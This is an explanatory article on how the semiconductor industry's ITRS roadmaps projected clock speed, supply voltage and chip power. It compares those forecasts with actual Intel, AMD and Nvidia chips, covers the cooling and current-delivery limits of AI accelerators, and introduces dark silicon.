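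Early plans for ITRS 2.0 described a smartphone and a "microserver", a small server with modest processors that data centres can pack densely. The planned metrics for the smartphone were computing and multimedia performance, wireless bandwidth, battery life, the cost of parts and the heat the case can shed. Those for the data centre were computing performance, network throughput, floor space and energy efficiency. Cooling was an important reason for the change because it could account for more than 35 percent of a data centre's electricity costs.

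In the roadmaps, a conventional rack server had limits of 150 watts per processor and 500 watts for the whole system, while a microserver had limits of 12 watts for its processor and 100 watts for the system. The group projected that a unit of rack space would hold 16 processor cores in 2013 and 45 in 2019, an increase of 19 percent a year, with slower growth after that. Clock speed would rise by 4 percent a year from 3.46 gigahertz.

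Engineers still collected data on individual chips and projected their clock frequency and area, but they now used these as inputs to a block diagram of the complete system. A system metric is closer to what a data-centre operator pays for, and it includes memory, networking and cooling, which the old microprocessor model left out. However, it is harder to translate into transistor requirements, because a system can also become more efficient through better software or a different mix of chips.

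The microserver projections still imply a demanding target for the chips. Growth in core count and clock frequency would together raise core cycles per second in each unit of rack space by 24 percent a year until 2019. If power per unit of rack space stayed constant, the energy per core cycle would have to fall by about 19 percent a year.

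## The projections of clock frequency and supply voltage

Errors in the projected clock frequency and supply voltage carried over into the roadmaps' power figures. The 2001 edition projected that the fastest processors of 2016 would run at 28.8 gigahertz on a supply of 0.4 volts. Intel's fastest mainstream desktop processor on sale in 2016 ran at up to 4.2 gigahertz, which required about 1.2 volts. The two errors have a common cause, but the working groups had raised the voltage projection by 2005 and did not lower the clock projection until 2007.

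### Counting a clock cycle in gate delays

Up to the 2000 update, the ITRS working groups assumed that the maximum clock frequency would double with each technology generation. Faster transistors accounted for a factor of about 1.4. The other factor of 1.4 came from pipelining, which splits each instruction into shorter stages so that less work has to fit into one clock cycle.

To separate the two effects, the design group measured the clock cycle in fanout-of-4 inverter delays. An inverter, the simplest logic gate, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. One such delay is the time an inverter takes to drive a load equal to the input capacitance of four copies of itself, with no wire in between.

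The device group tracked transistor speed with the quantity CV/I, the switching delay of a single transistor, and one inverter delay is roughly 14 times that. If N is the number of inverter delays in a cycle, the clock frequency is:

f = 1 ÷ (N × 14 × CV/I)

According to the 2001 System Drivers chapter of the ITRS, a clock cycle lasted 32 inverter delays at the 180-nanometre generation and 26 at 130 nanometres. This reduction alone raises clock frequency by a factor of 1.23, well below the historical 1.4, so designers were already gaining less from shorter cycles.

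The design group gave three reasons why they would soon get nothing more:

- A clock circuit cannot produce well-formed pulses if the cycle is shorter than 6 to 8 inverter delays.
- The flip-flop, the circuit that holds a stage's result until the next clock tick, takes 2 to 3 delays itself. Faster storage circuits take 1 to 1.5.
- Some operations are hard to split, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading the processor's nearest cache. They set a practical minimum of 14 to 16 delays.

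The flip-flop's 3 delays take up 9 percent of a 32-delay cycle, 19 percent of a 16-delay cycle and 38 percent of an 8-delay cycle. An instruction that needs 290 delays of logic finishes in 10 cycles, or 320 delays, when each cycle is 32 delays long. With 16-delay cycles it needs 23 cycles, or 368 delays, so it takes 15 percent longer although the clock is twice as fast. The processor only gains from the faster clock if it can work on many instructions at once.

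The group therefore held the count at 16 delays from the 90-nanometre generation on. After that, the clock could speed up only as fast as the transistors did, unless designers found new kinds of circuit. The group also removed on-chip wire delay from the calculation, which earlier models had included. By 2001 designers were spreading long connections over several cycles, so these no longer determined the cycle time.

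This formula does not depend on power. In 2001 the group's reasons for ending the trend concerned only circuits and logic, although the same chapter contained a warning that processors could exceed their power limits twentyfold.

### The 2001 and 2005 projections

The 1999 edition projected that microprocessors would run at 2.1 gigahertz in 2001, and Design & Reuse (2001) reported that manufacturers were reaching this speed that year. The projections in the summary tables of the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) start lower, at 1.684 gigahertz, and rise to 5.2 gigahertz in 2005, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016.

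The projected clock frequency rises by a factor of 17 over the fifteen years, from 1.684 to 28.8 gigahertz. At 26 inverter delays per cycle, the first frequency implies a delay of 22.8 picoseconds. At 16 delays per cycle, the second implies 2.2 picoseconds. Fewer delays per cycle account for a factor of 1.6, and faster transistors account for the remaining factor of 10.5. Transistor speed therefore rises 17 percent a year, the rate the device group expected.

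This projection was cautious by the standards of the time. In a talk on the new model, Kahng (2002) compared the projection with those in the 1999 edition and the 2000 update, and with a scenario in which innovation doubles the clock frequency every two years. At that pace, the frequency would rise from 1.684 gigahertz in 2001 to about 300 gigahertz in 2016.

The System Drivers chapter of the 2005 ITRS lowered the minimum clock cycle from 16 inverter delays to 12, because newer studies of circuits and processor designs suggested that 10 to 12 was achievable. This change alone would raise the clock frequency by a factor of 1.33. The projected frequency for 2010 rose from 11.5 to 15.1 gigahertz, a factor of 1.31, so nearly all of the increase came from the new minimum.

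The projected long-term growth rate of clock frequency stayed at 17 percent a year. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) projected that transistor delay would fall by 14.7 percent a year after 2007, which would multiply frequency by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.147), or about 1.172, each year. Projected growth before 2007 was about 34 percent a year because the tables were based on designers reaching the minimum of 12 delays per clock cycle by then.

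The tables end with a projected clock frequency of 73.1 gigahertz in 2020. A cycle at that speed lasts 13.7 picoseconds. In that time light travels about 4 millimetres through empty space, less than a quarter of the width of the model server chip, which was almost 18 millimetres wide.

By 2005 the design group had added heat to its reasons against very short clock cycles, because affordable packages could not cool such processors. It still shortened the assumed cycle in that year's edition. It also calculated that by 2020, processors built with existing methods would exceed their package limits by nearly four times. This excess was much smaller than in 2001, but a chip running at the projected clock frequency still could not be cooled.

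### The 2007 reset

The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) projected that clock frequency would grow by about 8 percent a year or less, half the previous rate. Processor performance is the product of clock frequency and instructions completed per cycle. The industry now expected most performance gains to come from processor design and software, while keeping power under control.

The 2007 edition's clock frequency projections started at 4.7 gigahertz in 2007, under a constant-power model with a limit of about 120 watts. This was about half the 9.3 gigahertz that the 2005 edition had projected for the same year. For 2020, the projection fell from 73.1 to about 12.4 gigahertz, a reduction by a factor of almost 6.

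The reset also meant that transistor speed no longer limited the projected clock frequency. If transistors had improved as the 2005 edition required, a 4.7-gigahertz cycle would have lasted about 24 inverter delays in 2007, twice the minimum. By 2020 the model's cycle would have lasted about 71 delays, close to the value for processors of the late 1980s.

The System Drivers chapter of the 2011 ITRS still described the 2007 model, in which clock frequency grows by a factor of at most 1.25 per generation. At that maximum rate, the 2007 figure of 4.7 gigahertz would reach 7.34 gigahertz (4.7 × 1.25²) in 2013, two three-year generations later. But the summary tables of the same edition had lowered the projected growth to 4 percent a year, and the 2013 edition cut the figure for 2013 to 5.5 gigahertz.

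### Projected and actual clock speeds

The table compares three projections of clock frequency with the actual clocks of desktop processors that Intel sold in the same years. The column for the 2007 model is calculated from its starting value, multiplied by 1.25 every three years. The roadmap gave this as the maximum growth, so the values in that column are upper limits. The factor in brackets is the projection divided by the actual clock.

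| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2005 edition (GHz) | 2007 model (GHz) | Actual processor (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 (0.8×) | – | – | Pentium 4, 2.0 |
| 2004 | 4.0 (1.05×) | – | – | Pentium 4, 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 (2.2×) | 9.3 (3.1×) | 4.7 (1.6×) | Core 2 Extreme QX6850, 3.0 |
| 2010 | 11.5 (3.2×) | 15.1 (4.2×) | 5.9 (1.6×) | Core i7-980X, 3.6 |
| 2013 | 19.3 (5.0×) | 23.0 (5.9×) | 7.3 (1.9×) | Core i7-4770K, 3.9 |
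| 2016 | 28.8 (6.8×) | 39.7 (9.4×) | 9.2 (2.2×) | Core i7-6700K, 4.2 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 (13.8×) | 12.4 (2.3×) | Core i9-10900K, 5.3 |
| 2024 | – | – | 16.6 (2.7×) | Core i9-14900KS, 6.2 |

The 2001 projection was accurate for three years. It was only 5 percent too high in 2004, when Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz. After that, clock frequencies fell while the projection kept rising. The 2005 edition, published a year after the Pentium 4 peaked, called for processors to more than double that frequency by 2007. It was therefore further off than the 2001 edition in every later year that both cover, although it was based on four more years of data.

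The 2007 model was much closer, but its error also grows over time. Extended to 2026, the last year the 2011 edition covers, it gives about 19 gigahertz, three times the 6.2 gigahertz that Intel reached in 2024.

The error factors depend on which processors and clock speeds are used for comparison. From 2010 on, the actual values are the highest speeds the chips reach for short periods on one or two cores. The chips run slower with all cores busy, so using those speeds would make the errors larger. Using IBM's server processors would make them smaller, because their clocks were faster than those of Intel's desktop chips. The POWER6 ran at 4.7 gigahertz in 2007, the model's starting value, and the processor in IBM's zEC12 mainframe ran at 5.5 gigahertz in 2012. Compared with the mainframe chip, the 2007 model was only 1.3 times too high for 2013 and the 2001 edition 3.5 times. These IBM machines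 were expensive and had unusually good cooling, so they show what was possible more than what was typical.

The computer scientist Igor Markov similarly notes that the industry once expected 10 gigahertz at the 45-nanometre generation, while real processors ran at 3 to 4. The roadmap tables support this. They placed 45 nanometres in 2010 and projected 11.5 gigahertz for that year in the 2001 edition and 15.1 in the 2005 edition. Intel began selling 45-nanometre processors in late 2007, but even for that year the two editions projected 6.7 and 9.3 gigahertz.

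### The supply voltage

The working groups wanted a lower supply voltage because it reduces power, suits transistors with shorter channels, and slows wear of the thin insulator under the gate. From 2001, the summary tables gave separate voltages for three types of transistor, since designers choose the voltage to balance speed against power. The values for high-performance transistors apply to fast processors.

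In the 2001 edition of the roadmap, the projected supply voltage falls from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016, though the device group's table starts at 1.2 volts. The 1999 edition had projected a lower voltage sooner, 0.3 volts by 2014.

The 2005 edition raised the projected supply voltage considerably. Its projection starts at 1.1 volts in 2005 and falls only to 0.9 volts by 2013. High-performance processors would reach 0.5 volts some time after 2018, whereas the 2001 edition had projected this for 2013. Slides by Peter Zeitzoff with preliminary data for the 2005 edition show 0.8 volts for 2016, twice the value in the 2001 edition.

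The next table compares these projections with approximate core voltages of Intel desktop processors running near their highest clock frequency. Manufacturers set the voltage separately for each chip, so the voltages listed for the processors could be off by about 0.1 volts. The factor in brackets is the actual voltage divided by the projected voltage.

| Year | 2001 edition (V) | 2005 edition (V) | Actual processor, approximate (V) |
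|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.1 (1.6×) | – | 1.75 |
| 2005 | 0.9 (1.4×) | 1.1 (1.2×) | 1.3 |
| 2007 | 0.7 (1.9×) | 1.1 (1.2×) | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 0.6 (2.0×) | 1.0 (1.2×) | 1.2 |
| 2013 | 0.5 (2.2×) | 0.9 (1.2×) | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 0.4 (3.0×) | 0.8 (1.5×) | 1.2 |

These factors are smaller than those for the clock, but power grows with the square of the voltage. A voltage three times as high as projected therefore means nine times the power for the same switching. The 2005 edition's projection for 2016 was too low by a factor of 1.5, which still more than doubles the power.

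The 2001 edition's supply voltage projection was too low even for 2001. It assumed a 130-nanometre transistor, but the Pentium 4 of that year was a 180-nanometre chip. When Intel moved the Pentium 4 to 130 nanometres in January 2002, the chip still needed 1.5 volts.

The comparison somewhat overstates the 2005 edition's error, because desktop processors need extra voltage to reach their highest clock speeds. Processors with many slower cores often run below 1 volt, close to the edition's projections.

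The voltage targets for the other two types of transistor changed differently. The 2001 edition gave the fastest transistor the lowest voltage for 2016, 0.4 volts. Since a higher voltage makes a transistor faster, it could run at 0.4 volts only because the device group allowed it to leak heavily. By 2005, the low-operating-power transistor had the lowest target for 2016, 0.5 volts, while the fast transistor stayed near 0.8.

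### How the clock target kept the voltage up

As the supply voltage falls, a transistor either gets slower or needs a lower threshold voltage, which makes it leak more. The 2001 edition projected a drop in supply voltage from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. With the threshold kept at 0.3 volts, a transistor at the lower supply voltage would be 2.9 times slower than if the threshold were reduced in proportion, to 0.11 volts. That reduction would make it leak about 80 times as much.

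A clock target that rises by 17 percent a year requires fast transistors, and a power limit requires low leakage. The supply voltage must therefore stay high to keep the transistors fast without a very low threshold. But the high voltage raises dynamic power, so the chip can no longer run at the target clock within the power limit.

The device group based its choices on the clock target. Slides by Sugii (2006) for a Japanese roadmap workshop describe three measures of a transistor: CV/I for speed, CV² for switching energy, and off-current for standby power. For the high-performance transistor in the 2005 edition, the group put speed first and kept the improvement of 17 percent a year. It also planned to use the conventional flat transistor for as long as possible, and accepted a higher off-current as a result. The slides put the high-performance transistor's leakage at about 100 nanoamperes,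 compared with 1 nanoampere for the low-operating-power transistor and 0.01 for the low-standby-power one.

The error in projected voltage contributed to the error in projected clock frequency. A chip that runs at a higher voltage than projected can stay within the projected power only if its clock is lower than projected by the square of the ratio between the two voltages. For 2016, the 2001 edition projected a clock of 28.8 gigahertz at 0.4 volts. At the actual 1.2 volts, the same power would allow a clock of 28.8 × (0.4 ÷ 1.2)², or 3.2 gigahertz.

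| Year | 2001 edition's clock, corrected for voltage (GHz) | 2005 edition's clock, corrected for voltage (GHz) | Actual clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| 2013 | 4.0 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| 2016 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 4.2 |

With this correction, the 2001 edition's clock projection comes close to the actual clocks, which suggests that the original projection failed mainly because the voltage did not fall. The close match is partly luck, because an error of 0.1 volts in the actual voltage changes the corrected values by 15 to 20 percent, and the calculation leaves out leakage and any error in the projected capacitance.

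The 2005 edition remains three to four times too high even after the correction. Its voltages are much more realistic, but its clock projection still comes from the formula based on gate delays, which has no term for power. Its projected frequency times voltage squared rises fourfold between 2005 and 2016. In the 2001 edition, the product rises by a factor of only 2.3 between 2001 and 2016, because the steep fall in voltage offsets most of the increase in frequency. Raising the voltage without lowering the clock therefore made the 2005 edition less consistent with a power limit than the 2001 edition, at least for dynamic power.

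The 2007 model included the power limit, but it still depended on a falling voltage. If the voltage stays flat and the model's assumptions about capacitance and activity hold, the clock must slow by 16 percent per generation to keep power constant. Starting from 4.7 gigahertz in 2007, it would fall to 2.8 gigahertz in 2016. Intel's Xeon E5-2699 v4, a 22-core server processor released that year, had a base clock of 2.2 gigahertz.

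## Cooling limits and the rise of watts per chip

From 2007 the ITRS design group held processor power at about 120 watts. By 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators (processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks), was selling one with a power limit of 1,400 watts. Most of the roadmaps' power limits depended on what buyers would pay for cooling, and buyers of AI accelerators would pay far more than buyers of ordinary servers.

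### Thermal resistance

Heat from a chip's transistors passes through the silicon, a thin layer of paste or soft metal, usually a metal lid and a second layer of paste, and then into a heat sink that hands it to moving air or liquid. Each step resists the flow. Engineers add the steps into one number, the thermal resistance R, in degrees per watt, which gives the chip's temperature:

T_chip = T_coolant + P × R

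If the air entering a server is at 35 degrees Celsius and the chip must stay below 85, the temperature difference available for cooling is 50 degrees. A 100-watt chip then needs a thermal resistance of at most 0.5 degrees per watt, a 200-watt chip 0.25 and a 700-watt chip 0.07. A package's power limit therefore depends on both temperatures and the cooling equipment.

A chip's maximum temperature is hard to raise because heat wears out wires and transistors sooner and makes transistors leak more current. Figures in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) for Intel's 250-nanometre transistor, with a threshold of 450 millivolts, imply that heating it from 30 to 100 degrees multiplies its leakage by about 13. This leakage heats the chip further, so a better cooler also reduces the power the chip draws.

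### Hot spots and supply current

Nvidia's H100 accelerator (2022) has a power limit of 700 watts and a chip area of 8.14 square centimetres, an average of 86 watts per square centimetre. Some of that power goes to memory in the same package, so the average for the processor is somewhat lower.

Average power density understates the cooling problem because arithmetic circuits produce much more heat per unit of area than cache memory. A layer of paste might plausibly add 10 degrees for every watt per square millimetre passing through it. At the H100's average density of 0.86 watts per square millimetre, the paste adds about 9 degrees, but over a block of circuits at three times the average it adds 26. The extra 17 degrees use up a third of the 50 available, although sideways heat flow in the silicon reduces the difference somewhat. A bigger heat sink does not help much because the paste lies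 between the chip and the sink.

Intel slides by Hu (2008) described total power as capped but hot spots as still a big issue. The ITRS working groups had calculated maximum power from the area of the whole chip. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Executive Summary* (2011) reported that they planned to use the area of the hot spots instead, starting with the 2012 update.

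A chip's supply current is its power divided by its voltage, so a 700-watt chip at 0.8 volts draws 875 amperes, while a household circuit carries 10 to 20. If the path from the voltage regulator to the chip has a resistance of only 0.1 milliohms, the voltage drops by 0.09 volts along it, 11 percent of the supply, and 77 watts turn into heat outside the chip. Doubling the current doubles the voltage drop and quadruples the heat.

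The current enters through thousands of small contacts under the chip. In the 2011 edition, processors use about two thirds of their contacts for power and ground. A chip with 6,000 contacts would use 2,000 to bring the current in and 2,000 to take it out, each carrying about 0.44 amperes. The design group noted that the number of contacts had to grow more slowly than the number of transistors to keep packages affordable, and that this left chip architects and software writers to manage the larger currents.

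### Borkar's extrapolation

Shekhar Borkar, then director of Intel's circuit research laboratory, extended the power trends of Intel's processors to 2010. He assumed that in each technology generation the clock frequency would double, the supply voltage would fall by 30 percent, the switched capacitance per unit of area would grow by 30 to 35 percent and the chip would grow by 25 percent. Together these changes multiply power by about 1.6 per generation, or by 3.3 if the voltage stays constant.

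Borkar calculated that power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 in 2010, or about 10,000 if voltage did not fall. Current would grow from 100 to about 3,000 amperes. These totals left out leakage, which he expected to grow fivefold per generation on a chip of constant size. The 2,000-watt figure is high even under his own assumptions. If power grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation, a twentyfold rise takes about six generations. That would require a new generation every 1.8 years, but he gave two to three years as the usual interval.

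He proposed that chips stop growing. A chip 15 millimetres across would stay around 100 watts and draw about 300 amperes, and one of 22 millimetres would use about 200 watts and 500 amperes. He considered both targets realistic. But they imply supply voltages of 0.33 and 0.4 volts, and desktop processors in 2010 ran at about 1.2 volts near their top speed. Raising the larger chip from 0.4 to 1.2 volts would multiply its switching power by nine, to 1,800 watts. Limiting chip size was therefore not enough, and chipmakers also had to stop doubling clock frequency.

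### The roadmaps' allowable power

The summary tables of each ITRS edition had a row called "allowable maximum power", with separate values for fast processors with a heat sink, cheaper desktop processors and battery-powered devices. The table below shows the values for fast processors with a heat sink, in watts. The 2001 values come from the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), and Electronic Design's *The Road Ahead for Power Electronics* (2010) reprinted the 2009 row.

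| Year | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | 2009 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 | – | – |
| 2007 | 190 | 189 | – |
| 2010 | 218 | 198 | 146 |
| 2013 | 251 | 198 | 149 |
| 2016 | 288 | 198 | 130 |
| 2022 | – | 198 | 130 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 310 | 310 | 260 |
| Power density in 2016 (W/cm²) | 93 | 64 | 50 |

The working groups lowered the allowance for 2016 by more than half in eight years. In 2001 they expected cooling to improve steadily, by about 5 percent a year after 2007. By 2007 they expected almost no improvement, and by 2009 a small decline.

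The power row in the summary table often disagreed with the processor chapter of the same edition. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition System Drivers* (2001) gave a limit of 155 watts, or 50 watts per square centimetre, for an air-cooled server chip, while the summary table allowed 288 watts for 2016. The power management gap of more than 20 would have been about half as large if measured against the summary table.

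The 2007 ITRS gave two different power limits as the reason for slower growth in its clock projections. A note under the clock table in the summary cited the need to keep a chip within an affordable 200 watts, while the processor chapter cited a stable maximum of about 120. The design group took 120 watts from processors on sale, and 200 watts was the most that the cooling of an expensive product should have to handle, so both figures could be right. But they lead to very different clock projections. At the same voltage and switching activity, a 200-watt chip can run 1.67 times as fast as a 120-watt chip, which is more than the growth the model allowed over two generations.

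The 2009 edition removed most of the disagreement by lowering the row's values to between 130 and 161 watts. The long-term value of 130 watts matches the limit Kahng gives for the constant-power model.

### Limits of physics and limits of cost

These watt figures are not physical limits, because engineers can remove more heat with a larger heat sink, faster air, a colder coolant or liquid cooling. Physical laws do determine how fast leakage grows with temperature, how well silicon and copper conduct heat and how much heat a litre of air can carry.

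The roadmaps described the 50 watts per square centimetre of 2001 as applying to "cost-effective packaging" with forced air, and the 200 watts per chip of 2007 as an "affordable" maximum. Of the design group's reasons for the 120 watts, only reliability is partly physical, and it also depends on how long a buyer wants the chip to last. The 2001 and 2007 editions both predicted, in a note to the allowable-power row, that system cooling and testing would limit power more than the package would. Testing limits power because the factory has to run each chip at high power and cool it during the test.

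In *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition System Drivers* (2011), the design group estimated that packages would be able to remove 200 watts per square centimetre by 2026, the figure closest to a technical limit. This is 520 watts for the edition's 260-square-millimetre server chip, more than four times the 120 watts in the model. The group wrote that even such packages could not support high voltages and fast clocks cost-effectively.

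The 2007 table is also evidence that the server chip was not close to a physical limit. From 2016, the power limit for the cheaper desktop processor was 151 watts on 140 square millimetres, or 108 watts per square centimetre, while the server chip stayed at 64 watts per square centimetre. Part of the difference arises because heat from a small chip spreads out more easily in the lid above it. But if the industry expected to cool 108 watts per square centimetre in an ordinary desktop computer, it could have cooled more than 64 in a server at some price.

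Air cooling has practical limits. *Towards a Thermal Moore's Law* (2007) compared demand trends for desktop processors with the ITRS, calculated the heat-sink resistance that each generation's power density would require, and predicted a consistent limit for air cooling from the trend. It also examined one alternative, thermoelectric coolers, which are solid devices that pump heat when a current flows through them. These coolers draw power themselves, so the system has to dispose of more heat in total.

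### The power of chips on sale

Thermal design power (TDP) is the sustained power that a chip's cooling must be able to remove. The next table lists the TDP, or the equivalent maximum module power, that manufacturers specify for leading server processors and AI accelerators. The die count includes only logic chips, not memory. The last column divides the package's power evenly among these dies, which overstates the power of an accelerator die because the package's power includes memory.

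| Year | Product | Power per package (W) | Logic dies | Power per die (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Intel Xeon X5680 | 130 | 1 | 130 |
| 2016 | Intel Xeon E5-2699 v4 | 145 | 1 | 145 |
| 2017 | Intel Xeon Platinum 8180 | 205 | 1 | 205 |
| 2019 | AMD EPYC 7742 | 225 | 9 | 25 |
| 2022 | AMD EPYC 9654 | 360 | 13 | 28 |
| 2024 | AMD EPYC 9965 | 500 | 13 | 38 |
| 2016 | Nvidia P100 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
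| 2017 | Nvidia V100 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| 2024 | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,200 | 2 | 600 |
| 2025 | Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 | 2 | 700 |

Server processors stayed close to the roadmap's constant-power assumption through 2016, when Intel's 145-watt processor was 12 percent above the 130 watts in the 2009 edition. In 2022, AMD's processor used 2.8 times that figure and 1.8 times the 198 watts in the 2007 edition. The assumption therefore described servers well for about a decade but forecast later power use poorly.

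The 2001 edition gave a figure of 288 watts for 2016, which was twice the power of Intel's server processor that year but almost the same as that of Nvidia's P100. The match with the P100 is largely a coincidence, because the roadmap assumed 310 square millimetres of silicon at 0.4 volts, while the P100 has 610 square millimetres and runs at more than twice that voltage.

Power density gives a better comparison. The P100 averaged 49 watts per square centimetre, the V100 37 and the A100 48. Nvidia's accelerators therefore stayed below the 2001 processor chapter's figure of 50 watts per square centimetre through 2020, and the company increased power mainly by using larger chips. The H100 then reached 86, but server makers still cooled many of these chips with air, using tall heat sinks and strong fans in servers several times the usual height. The ITRS had ruled out this kind of expense.

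From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, power per package doubled while power per die stayed at 700 watts. Each Blackwell package holds two dies of about the maximum size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. Nvidia could not make a single die much larger than the H100's, so it added a second one. AMD's server processors follow the same pattern with smaller dies. Their power per package more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, but none of their dies uses nearly as much power as Intel's single-die processor of 2010.

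Placing two dies side by side doubles the area through which heat leaves the silicon, so the temperature rise across the paste under the lid is no larger than it was for one die. The heat sink and coolant still have to remove the full 1,400 watts, which is why liquid cooling is used.

### What raised the ceiling

Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. If the coolant warms by 15 degrees, a 700-watt chip needs about 39 litres of air per second but only 0.7 litres of water per minute. In a typical liquid-cooled server, the water runs through fine channels in a metal plate that sits directly on the package. This plate is thinner than an air heat sink, so engineers can pack the chips closer together.

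IBM sold water-cooled mainframes in the 1980s, before CMOS reduced the heat enough for air cooling to suffice again. The roadmap groups knew that liquid cooling worked but left it out of their power limit for affordable cooling, because pumps, pipes and the risk of leaks were hard to justify in a desktop computer or office server.

High power is easier to justify economically in an AI accelerator than in a desktop processor. Around 2003, engineers estimated that each additional watt added about a dollar to the cost of a package. At that rate, going from 120 to 700 watts adds about 580 dollars, which would have been prohibitive for a desktop processor selling for a few hundred. An H100 sold for more than 20,000 dollars. Running it at 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly 600 dollars at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. A buyer who has paid that much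 for the chip has good reason to accept more watts if they make it noticeably faster.

Faster connections between chips are another reason to accept dense, hot systems. Training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange data constantly, and copper cables can carry data at the highest speeds for only a few metres. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system therefore puts 72 Blackwell packages into one rack and cools them with liquid. At 1,200 watts each, the packages can draw 86 kilowatts, and the whole rack draws about 120. Removing that heat with air that warms by 15 degrees would take almost 7 cubic metres of air per second.

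### What limits package power now

Memory is often the least heat-tolerant part of the package. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. These chips store each bit as a small charge that leaks away faster when hot, so they need more frequent refreshing, typically twice as often above about 85°C. Heat from the lower chips in a stack must pass through the upper ones to reach the cooler, and the processor warms the stack from the side. Adding chips to a stack for more capacity worsens both problems.

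The thermal chapter of the IEEE's *Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap* (2023), which covers packages that combine several chips, lists this heating of one chip by another among its main challenges. It also lists the parts' different temperature limits, rising total power and power density, and uncertainty about how well the paste will work in larger packages. Large packages bend as they heat up, so the gap the paste has to fill can vary across the surface.

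Delivering current gets harder with each added die. Blackwell Ultra at 0.8 volts would need up to 1,750 amperes if all of its 1,400 watts went to the logic. Over the 0.1-milliohm path used above, this would lose 0.18 volts and 306 watts. Designers avoid such losses by sending power across the circuit board at about 50 volts, where 1,400 watts needs only 28 amperes, and converting it to the chip's voltage as close to the package as possible. Some place the converters directly under the package, which shortens the path but takes up space that other components could use.

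Racks also have to carry large currents. A 120-kilowatt rack with a 50-volt supply distributes 2,400 amperes through its metal bars. In March 2025 Nvidia presented plans for 2027 with four large dies per package and racks of 600 kilowatts, which would need 12,000 amperes at 50 volts. Two months later the company proposed supplying racks at 800 volts, which reduces the current to 750 amperes. Few existing data centres can supply or cool a 600-kilowatt rack, so the building can also limit how much power a chip uses.

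The packaging roadmap suggests using more dies rather than larger ones. Its manufacturing table keeps the chip size for high-performance and data-centre products at 750 square millimetres in every year. The IEEE also keeps the sizes of the smaller chips in phones and sensors constant. At the H100's power density, a 750-square-millimetre die would use 645 watts. Four of them would use about 2,600 watts and draw over 3,200 amperes at 0.8 volts.

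Packages with two dies may already be close to that power. Most press reports put Rubin, Nvidia's generation for 2026, at 1,800 to 2,300 watts per package. At 0.8 volts, that is 2,250 to 2,900 amperes. Borkar's extrapolation for 2010 was 2,000 watts and 3,000 amperes, but for a single chip.

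## The dark silicon forecast

Few buyers will pay for the cooling that AI accelerators need, so most chips have to work within a modest power limit. Since supply voltage stopped falling, the energy per switching event has dropped by only about 30 percent per generation. It would have to drop by half to offset a doubling of the transistor count. Some transistors therefore have to stay off or run slowly, and engineers call this part of the chip dark silicon. In *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011), Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar write that they believe Mike Muller, chief technology officer of the chip designer ARM, coined the term.

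In 2011 a widely cited study concluded that dark silicon would soon end the gains from adding processor cores. By 2024 AMD was selling a server processor with 192 cores, which can all run at once, but only well below their top speed.

### Three generations on a fixed power budget

Suppose a chip uses its whole power budget when every circuit runs at full speed. Three generations later, the same area holds eight times as many transistors. The table shows what share of them the same budget can run at the new clock speed. The first three rows assume capacitance per transistor falls to 0.7 of its previous value each generation. The last row uses 2011 estimates by Borkar and the computer scientist Andrew Chien, in which capacitance falls to 0.75.

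| Change per generation | Power of the full chip | Share running after 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage × 0.7, clock × 1.43 (Dennard scaling) | × 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Constant voltage, clock × 1.43 | × 2.0 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| Constant voltage, constant clock | × 1.4 | 71% | 51% | 36% |
| Voltage × 0.95, clock × 1.15 | × 1.56 | 64% | 41% | 27% |

If the clock speed stays constant, 36 percent of the chip rather than 13 percent can run after three generations, but its transistors could by then switch 2.9 times as fast as the clock requires. The calculation also treats all circuits alike, whereas real chips contain a lot of cache, which switches rarely, so they can keep more of their area powered.

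*Is Dark Silicon Useful?* (Taylor, 2012) illustrates the choice designers face with a 65-nanometre chip that has four cores running at 1.8 gigahertz. Two generations later, 16 cores fit into the same area, and each could run at 3.6 gigahertz. At constant voltage, however, the energy per switching event has only halved, so the power budget allows 14.4 core-gigahertz (the number of cores times their clock speed). This is twice the original 7.2 but a quarter of the 57.6 that the transistors could deliver. The designer can run four cores at 3.6 gigahertz and leave 12 off, run eight at 1.8, or run all 16 at 0.9. Taylor says the industry chose eight cores.

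His group at the University of California, San Diego tested the trend on a 40-square-millimetre design filled with copies of one small arithmetic circuit. With a budget of 3 watts, 5 percent of the chip could run at full speed in a 90-nanometre process and 1.8 percent at 45 nanometres. The share fell by a factor of 2.8 over two generations, less than the factor of 4 implied by the second row of the table. The percentages are low partly because the design contained no cache, so their decline is more informative than their level.

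### The models in the 2011 study

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, asked whether processors in 2024 could be 32 times as fast as those of 2008. Five doublings of the core count would give that gain if programs could use all the cores and the chip could power them. The researchers combined models of transistors, single cores and whole chips.

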